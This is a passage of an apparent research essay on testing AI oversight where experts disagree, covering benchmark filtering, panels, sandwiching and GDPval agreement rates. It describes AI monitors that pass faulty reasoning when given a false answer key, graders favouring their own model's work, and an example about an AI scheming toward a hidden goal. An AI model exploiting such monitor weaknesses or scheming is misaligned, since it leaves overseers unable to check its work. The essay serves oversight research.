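Defenders of filtering want a clean measurement first, because if supervisors do badly on a test with many doubtful answers, nobody can tell whether the method or the answer key was at fault. Phan and colleagues kept HLE's answers short and easy to verify so that a program could grade them, which means every new model can be scored in the same way with little effort. They also say that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but would not by itself show that a model could do research.

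Filtering can also increase a test's statistical power, even though it removes items. If 15% of the yes/no reference answers are wrong, a test needs about twice as many items to detect the same difference between two methods as it would with no wrong answers. A filter that removed every wrong answer would therefore increase power if it kept more than about half of the items, assuming that the two methods differ as much on those items as on the rest. Requiring six of eight chemists to agree would keep enough items, but requiring seven would not. Either filter would help *ChemExplain* little, because few of its reference answers seem to be wrong.

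Some questions that experts dispute are also unclear rather than deep. In HealthBench, disagreement rose when information was missing or wording was ambiguous but not when the medicine itself was uncertain, so filtering out disputed cases there might mostly remove badly specified ones.

The strongest argument for filtering is that failure on clear items is informative. If a method can't help people catch mistakes that every expert recognises, it is unlikely to help them catch subtler ones. Success is harder to interpret, because the same method might help supervisors look up facts but mislead them about borderline cases.

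### Monitors that can see the answer

Even a correct and undisputed answer can distort a test if the supervisor sees it. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight AI monitors 237 worked solutions to HLE physics problems and asked them to flag any with an error in the reasoning. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The monitors scored 0.637 without the reference answer, 0.712 with an answer they were told not to trust, and 0.796 with one they were told was correct.

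Nearly all of the improvement in catching errors came from solutions that reached a wrong answer, where the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points. A monitor can flag such a solution by comparing its last line with the reference answer, without checking any physics. On the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the share flagged fell by 8 points (95% confidence interval for the change: −20 to +3). There is therefore no evidence that the reference answer improved detection of these solutions, even though the instructions included a warning that a right answer does not guarantee sound reasoning.

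The overall score can be misleading. A rule that flags a solution only when its answer differs from the reference would score 0.888 on this test, well above the monitors' average, but would miss all 24 solutions with hidden errors.

The 24 solutions are a small sample, and most of their errors were minor. The model repaired eight of the errors or abandoned the approaches that contained them, and only two errors undermined the argument for the final answer. So the study can't rule out a modest benefit or harm from seeing the answer. It also tested AI monitors, and people might use a trusted answer differently.

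Yeadon and colleagues got clearer evidence by changing only the reference answer. For 82 solutions with wrong answers, they told seven of the monitors that the wrong answer was correct. The share of solutions flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true reference answer and 39 points lower than with no reference answer. In 177 cases, a monitor working without a reference answer had identified the exact faulty step. The monitors passed the solution as sound in 98 of those cases when given the false answer, compared with two when given the true one.

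The researchers also paired 50 sound solutions with a false reference answer, and the share flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor flagged a step in the middle of the reasoning, where the researchers had found nothing wrong. False reference answers also affected better monitors. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the faulty solutions in this comparison without a reference answer, but 19% with the matching false answer.

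Supervisors who are shown the answer key can adopt its mistakes, and such shared errors inflate scores. This can happen without anyone deliberately tricking the supervisors, because some of the reference answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) are wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer as the key, a monitor that trusts the key may pass the solution, and the test will count that as a success.

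Filtering for expert agreement pushes test makers towards this kind of test. The physicists who piloted the study agreed far more often about whether a final answer was right than about which step first went wrong. A researcher who kept only the judgements with high agreement would therefore keep those about final answers and drop those about faulty steps, even though finding the faulty step is much better evidence that a monitor has followed the argument.

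## How can oversight be tested where experts disagree?

Limiting a test to questions experts agree on excludes many that people would most want help with. Researchers who keep the disputed questions need to score supervisors against something other than a single expert's answer. Several designs do this, and each handles a different cause of disagreement.

### Waiting for an outcome

Researchers can avoid relying on experts' opinions by having supervisors record their answers, then scoring those answers once a biopsy, an election or a finished experiment reveals the result. This method suits radiology and forecasting, but not asylum decisions or most medical advice, because later events rarely show whether a judge was right to refuse a claim or whether the advice was cautious enough.

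Outcomes also involve luck, so a test needs many of them. Suppose every event in a test has a 70% chance of happening. One oversight method leads people to forecast 70%, and another leaves them at 50%. Their average Brier scores should be 0.21 and 0.25, but researchers would need about 165 resolved questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The questions must also be independent, because fifty forecasts that all depend on one election are closer to one question than to fifty.

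In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute suggest using finished research projects to test oversight. They would choose projects whose results appeared after an AI model's training data ended, so that the model can't have memorised them. Non-experts would try to solve the same problems with the model's help, and the researchers would check whether the non-experts reached the known results.

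With this design, researchers don't have to wait for results, and the questions include real judgement calls, such as which line of work to pursue. But it assumes the known result is correct, and about a quarter of the reanalyses in Aczel and colleagues' project did not support the published conclusion. Projects that end with a clear result may also have been easier to judge from the start. Newer models leave fewer projects to choose from, so Bowkis and colleagues suggest using older, weaker models for some experiments.

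### Panels and adjudication

If no outcome will settle the question, researchers can ask several experts and combine their answers. This works best when individual experts are inconsistent but don't share a bias. *ProCARE* (2026), which tests an AI system that automates medical studies, used a panel of three clinicians and two statisticians. The panel's ICC was 0.84 for study designs, 0.79 for charts and 0.77 for written reports.

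Those figures describe the reliability of five people's ratings averaged together. The standard conversion gives only 0.40 to 0.51 for one person's ratings. The panel's average was therefore fairly reliable, even though its individual members' ratings were not very reliable. The higher figures would not apply to a later study that had one expert mark each report.

Voting helps less when the profession itself is divided. If 60% of specialists would answer "yes" to a question, the majority of a randomly chosen panel of five will vote "no" 32% of the time.

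Discussion can help when the disagreement comes from a faulty item, because graders can correct the item, which is better than outvoting the person who noticed the fault. *TripleGrader* (2026) describes software for people who grade short statements that a program has extracted from a text. In its worked example, three graders assess four statements drawn from one sentence of a code of ethics for software engineers. One grader marks a statement down because it omits the words "shall maintain". The graders discuss it, one of them proposes a corrected version, and they grade the new version.

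The graders' scores were close on the other three statements, but kappa was −0.32. *TripleGrader* uses kappa only to describe how consistently people apply the criteria, not to decide which statements enter the final set. Filtering statements by kappa could have excluded all four.

Agreement reached through discussion may also not extend to other panels, as the mock NIH panels showed. Researchers can check for this by keeping each expert's blind answers and having a second panel adjudicate some of the same items. If the second panel often reaches different verdicts, the reference answers depend on who took part.

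### Scoring against other experts

Researchers can keep every expert's answer, rather than reducing a panel to one answer, and measure how often a supervisor agrees with an expert chosen at random. They then compare that rate with how often the experts agree with one another. This works in any field where several experts can judge the same case, including law and policy.

Suppose experts agree with each other 70% of the time. Novices agree with them 55% of the time unaided and 66% with an AI assistant. The assistant has closed

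(66 − 55) / (70 − 55) = 11/15

of the gap, or 73%. A score of 66% looks poor on its own, but it is only four points below what another expert would get.

The fraction is imprecise. If each novice rate comes from 300 independent answers, the 95% confidence interval for the 11-point gain runs from about 3 to 19 points. Even if the experts' 70% were known exactly, the assistant might have closed anywhere from a fifth of the gap to all of it.

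A supervisor can also match experts and still be wrong. If these are yes/no questions with correct answers and everyone's mistakes are independent, experts who agree 70% of the time are right 82% of the time. The novices' accuracy then rises from 58% to 75%, which still closes 11/15 of their gap with the experts. But a supervisor who was always right would match an expert 82% of the time, so the experts' 70% agreement with each other is not the maximum a supervisor could reach.

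Shared mistakes cause more trouble. Suppose that experts tend to favour the right answer on 80 questions and the wrong answer on 20, and that each expert has an 82% chance of choosing the favoured answer. They still agree with each other 70% of the time. A supervisor who is always right matches them only 69% of the time, while one who always picks the favoured answer matches them 82% of the time, despite being wrong on 20 questions. An assistant that had learned from the experts' writing could push novices towards the favoured answer, which would raise their test scores even on the questions where that answer is wrong.

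Researchers can also score supervisors on whether they recognise that a question is disputed. If six out of ten clinicians would send a patient to hospital, researchers could ask a supervisor for the probability that a randomly chosen clinician would do so. The expected Brier score is 0.24 for an answer of 60% and 0.40 for an answer of 100%, so this scoring penalises false certainty. However, an answer of 50% scores 0.25, so the scoring hardly distinguishes it from 60%.

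This kind of scoring needs many experts per case. With five experts, the margin of error on a 60% share is more than 40 percentage points either way, and most cases in HealthBench had only two physicians. The score also measures how well someone predicts clinicians' answers, which may not be what the patient needs.

### How often do professionals agree about finished work?

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides a large test of agreement on professional work. OpenAI collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared an AI's work with a human's. They weren't told which was which, although the style sometimes revealed it, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

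Two professionals agreed 70.8% of the time, with half credit given when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Under this scoring, two graders who chose verdicts at random, in the same proportions as each other, would agree at least 50% of the time. Agreement beyond chance is therefore at most (0.708 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.42.

Weighted kappa is designed for ordered answers, and with linear weights it would give the same half credit for ties. Patwardhan and colleagues say kappa is less suitable here because the three verdicts are ordered, but that reason doesn't apply to weighted kappa.

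Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader, which agreed with professionals 65.7% of the time, only five points below the rate at which professionals agreed with each other. Counting only agreement above 50%, the grader reached about three-quarters of the human level. However, the grader runs on OpenAI's GPT-5, and it agreed less well with people about work by capable OpenAI models. They connect this to evidence that models favour their own answers, and still recommend human graders.

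Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. Some of this agreement would also occur by chance, since graders who nearly always prefer the human's work will usually agree. Both sources of agreement disappear as models improve.

*Remote Labor Index* (2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects, and its evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether an agent had completed a project to an acceptable standard. But the best agent at the time succeeded on only 2.5% of projects, and two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree 94% of the time. If agents succeeded on 40% of projects, chance agreement would be only 52%. The paper also predicts that agreement will fall as agents' work becomes more complex. The 94.4% therefore doesn't show how well people could judge more capable agents.

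When the evaluators compared two pieces of work and could call a tie, they gave the same verdict 56.9% of the time and picked opposite winners 5.9% of the time. If cases where only one evaluator called a tie count as half agreement, as in GDPval, their agreement rate was about 75%, close to the professionals' 70.8%.

Several tests from 2026 build on GDPval or resemble it, but rely less on professionals to mark the work:

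- systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* describes a version that ranks models through blind comparisons of their work with one another's, on a scale where human work scores about 1,000 points.
- *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) uses 201 of the GDPval tasks and scores them with a written marking scheme instead of comparisons.
- *DAYJOB* (2026) sets tasks such as writing appeal letters and credit memos, and uses an AI judge that can inspect the files.

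Using a ranking or a marking scheme makes testing cheaper, but it can't show how often two professionals would agree about the same work.

### Is the machine really as good as another person?

Other studies also use agreement between people as the benchmark for a machine. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* compared an automated grader with human graders of business cases. *RideWay* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools, compared its efficiency formula with the verdicts of two trained, non-specialist annotators. Zhou and colleagues checked whether a language model playing the part of a website user gave the same answers as people.

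| Study | What counts as a match | Two people | Machine and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Same verdict, with half credit for ties | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Scores within ten percentage points | 46.7% | 40% |
| *RideWay* | Same verdict | 78.3% | 52.2%, 60.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Same answer | 72.2% | 67.7% |

The business study correctly describes its two figures as close, but the human figure is also low and appears to rest on 30 pairs of scores. If 12 pairs instead of 14 had been within ten points, the human figure would also have been 40%.

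*RideWay* gives the clearest negative result, though the study used only 23 comparisons. Its formula did worse than either annotator on every measure. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.663 for the two annotators, and adding the formula as a third rater lowered it to 0.410.

The figures in the last row aren't directly comparable. Zhou and colleagues scored the simulated user only against answers on which people agreed. People matched that standard 100% of the time by definition, so the simulated user's 67.7% was much further behind them than the 72.2% listed for people suggests. A fair comparison would score the simulated user and one left-out person against the same people's answers to the same questions.

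### Supplying facts and asking narrower questions

Some disagreement disappears when experts have more information or answer narrower questions. Researchers can add missing facts to a case, such as a patient's age or the date of a contract. They can also split one broad judgement into several specific ones. These changes should help most in medicine and law, where two experts may fill the same gap with different assumptions. They won't settle a policy dispute between people who want different things.

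The evidence that adding missing facts would increase agreement is still indirect. Physicians in HealthBench disagreed more when information was missing, but nobody tested whether supplying it reduced the disagreement. An experiment could give one group of physicians the original cases and another group the same cases with the missing information added, then compare agreement within each group.

Narrower questions are already common. For *GDP.xlsx* (2026), professionals wrote spreadsheet requests that AI models had failed to handle, along with yes/no criteria for a good answer. Every task went through three rounds of review. An AI's attempt passes only if it meets every criterion.

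This all-or-nothing rule can bring back the disagreement that narrower questions remove. If two judges agree on 95% of criteria and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all ten criteria of a task only about 60% of the time. A single disputed mark has less effect on the share of criteria met, which *GDP.xlsx* also calculates.

Experts can also disagree about what the criteria should be. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, graders' scores diverged more when they wrote marking schemes with different levels of detail or gave partial credit differently. A shared marking scheme would make the scores more similar, but the test would then depend on the judgement of whoever wrote the scheme.

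A narrower question may also fail to test the skill that matters. For example, checking only the final answer to a physics problem gives little evidence of whether an overseer followed the reasoning.

### Asking experts only which answers are wrong

A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be confident that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such partial judgements to test AI systems on questions that no single expert can answer.

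Their method needs multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to a different specialty. For each question, the researchers pick one option at random and ask the relevant specialist whether it is correct. If the specialist says yes, the researchers have the answer. Otherwise, they rule out that option and check whether the AI chose it.

An AI that knows the answer never chooses an option that a specialist has correctly ruled out. An AI that is wrong chooses it by chance once in every K − 1 times, where K is the number of options. If q is the share of questions on which the AI avoids the ruled-out option, its accuracy is

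A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, an AI that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time has an accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

A "no" carries less information than a full answer, so it takes 1 + (K − 2)/A "no" answers to match the precision of one full answer, where K is the number of options and A is the AI's accuracy. That is about four for an AI with 70% accuracy on four-option questions, but 71 for an AI with 20% accuracy on 16-option questions.

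Yin and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they tested the method on company reports from 16 industries. In the smaller of two data sets, they estimated the AI's accuracy at 19% from full answers and 11% from rejections, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. On medical abstracts, where the AI was more accurate and the sample was larger, the estimates were 70% and 69%. Combining both kinds of answer gave more stable results.

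These experiments tested the mathematics without using real specialists. Yin and colleagues generated every "no" from an existing answer key, so the rejections never ruled out a correct answer. Real specialists would sometimes rule one out, and the formula magnifies those mistakes. If 5% of the rejections rule out the correct answer, a perfect AI would score 85% on questions with four options and only 25% on questions with 16. It would still score about 95% against an ordinary answer key with 5% of its answers wrong.

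The method therefore suits fields where specialists can rule things out with great confidence. Besides medicine, Yin and colleagues suggest software debugging, where engineers could say that a fault didn't come from their component. They acknowledge that specialties can overlap and that the method doesn't work when the boundary of the right answer is unclear. It also doesn't help with yes/no questions, such as whether to grant asylum, because ruling out one option means choosing the other.

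### Judging the finished document

Many tasks produce a plan, a report or a design rather than a choice from a list of options. Zhou and colleagues apply the sandwiching design to such tasks by having an expert assess the finished document. They treat this assessment as an approximate upper bound on what correct supervision could achieve.

In the website experiment, the system breaks the project into small decisions and asks users to choose between options or rank them. Users can also answer that they don't know or don't care. With GPT-5, the resulting specifications met 67.0% of the requirements in the target document, compared with 50.3% after an ordinary conversation.

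Zhou and colleagues used a language model as the main marker. In defence of this choice, they showed that three language models agreed on 87% to 90% of 80 marking tasks and that people considered only 0.5% of the criteria unreasonable. But the models could make the same mistakes, and approving a criterion is easier than judging whether a document meets it. A person with no expertise also used the system on ten cases, and the scores for those cases rose as the conversation went on.

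The published comparisons compare the system with simpler methods, not with experts supervising the same model. They show that the system helps, but not how much of the remaining 33 points an expert could have gained.

The design suits work that should follow a client's wishes, including some policy work. Experts who disagree about whether to raise the minimum wage might still agree on whether a draft law does what a particular minister wants. The design fails if experts can't agree on that either, and GDPval suggests they often disagree about finished work. A safer version would have several experts supervise the model separately and other experts mark all the documents blind, which would make the upper bound a range.

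### Do methods that work on clear questions transfer to unclear ones?

Most oversight experiments still use questions with agreed answers. Researchers disagree about whether the results apply to questions that lack agreed answers. This disagreement matters most for AI safety research, which some developers hope to hand over to AI.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear standards of success, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks lack clear standards, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The hard ones are those where human judgement is systematically wrong.

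They argue that safety research includes many of these hard tasks. Nobody can safely release a powerful AI to find out whether it will cause a disaster, so researchers must study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge what the results imply. If people approve flawed research, training an AI on their approval will teach it to produce flaws that people miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, or use arguments that people can't follow.

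Combining the evidence is another fuzzy task. Suppose ten papers each halve the odds that an AI is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. If the initial risk is 20% and the papers are independent, the risk falls to about 0.02%. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which still has a 10% chance of being false, and they provide no evidence if it is, the risk is about 2%. That is roughly 80 times higher, even though no paper contains a mistake.

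Existing oversight methods don't handle expert disagreement well, according to Bowkis and colleagues. In debate, for example, two AIs argue until their dispute comes down to one small point, which a person then judges. This assumes the person can judge that point correctly, but experts may disagree about it too. Breaking up a task still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true of safety research.

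The opposing view is that training on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will also improve AI on tasks that are hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues link this view to a 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. One example in its favour is that models already write well, although good writing has no simple definition. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can readily recognise good writing, so models could learn it directly from human feedback.

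That reply explains the example but does not show that transfer fails. A stronger argument for transfer follows from Cotra's suggestion that methods that succeed in sandwiching experiments would probably keep working. If one method helped novices in medicine, law and chemistry, it would be surprising if it stopped working exactly where experts could no longer check. But those successes would all come from tasks that somebody could check, so errors that experts also miss would never have counted against the method.

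There is little direct evidence. Zhou and colleagues trained their system on two of the five parts of a website specification and tested it on the other three. With feedback from both simulated users and an automated evaluator standing in for an expert, the average score on the untrained parts rose from 0.500 to 0.518. In a second set-up with GPT-5, it rose from 0.606 to 0.640. With user feedback alone, the score fell to 0.487 in the first set-up and rose only to 0.614 in the second. Scores were higher when the system also learned from the evaluator, but the changes were small and all five parts came from the same document.

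An experiment with human supervisors gives another reason for caution. Recchia and colleagues had 192 people use GPT-4 to answer difficult questions on which it was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but not overall. With that mix of questions, a loss of three points where the model is right cancels out a gain of nine points where it is wrong. On disputed questions, researchers couldn't make this comparison, because they wouldn't know when the model was wrong.

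Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments in which teams of people and AI tended to make worse decisions than the better of the two working alone, but showed gains when creating content. If the benefit of AI assistance varies that much between kinds of task, success on exam questions is weak evidence that assistance would improve research judgement.

Bowkis and colleagues think transfer can be studied with finished research projects and with sandwiching tasks, which experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard. Sandwiching tasks are easier to score, but finished projects are the better test of errors that experts share, because their results don't depend only on expert opinion. Researchers could try the same oversight methods on crisp questions and on finished projects to see whether the same method works best on both. If different methods worked best, scores on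 crisp questions would be a poor basis for choosing a method to supervise research.
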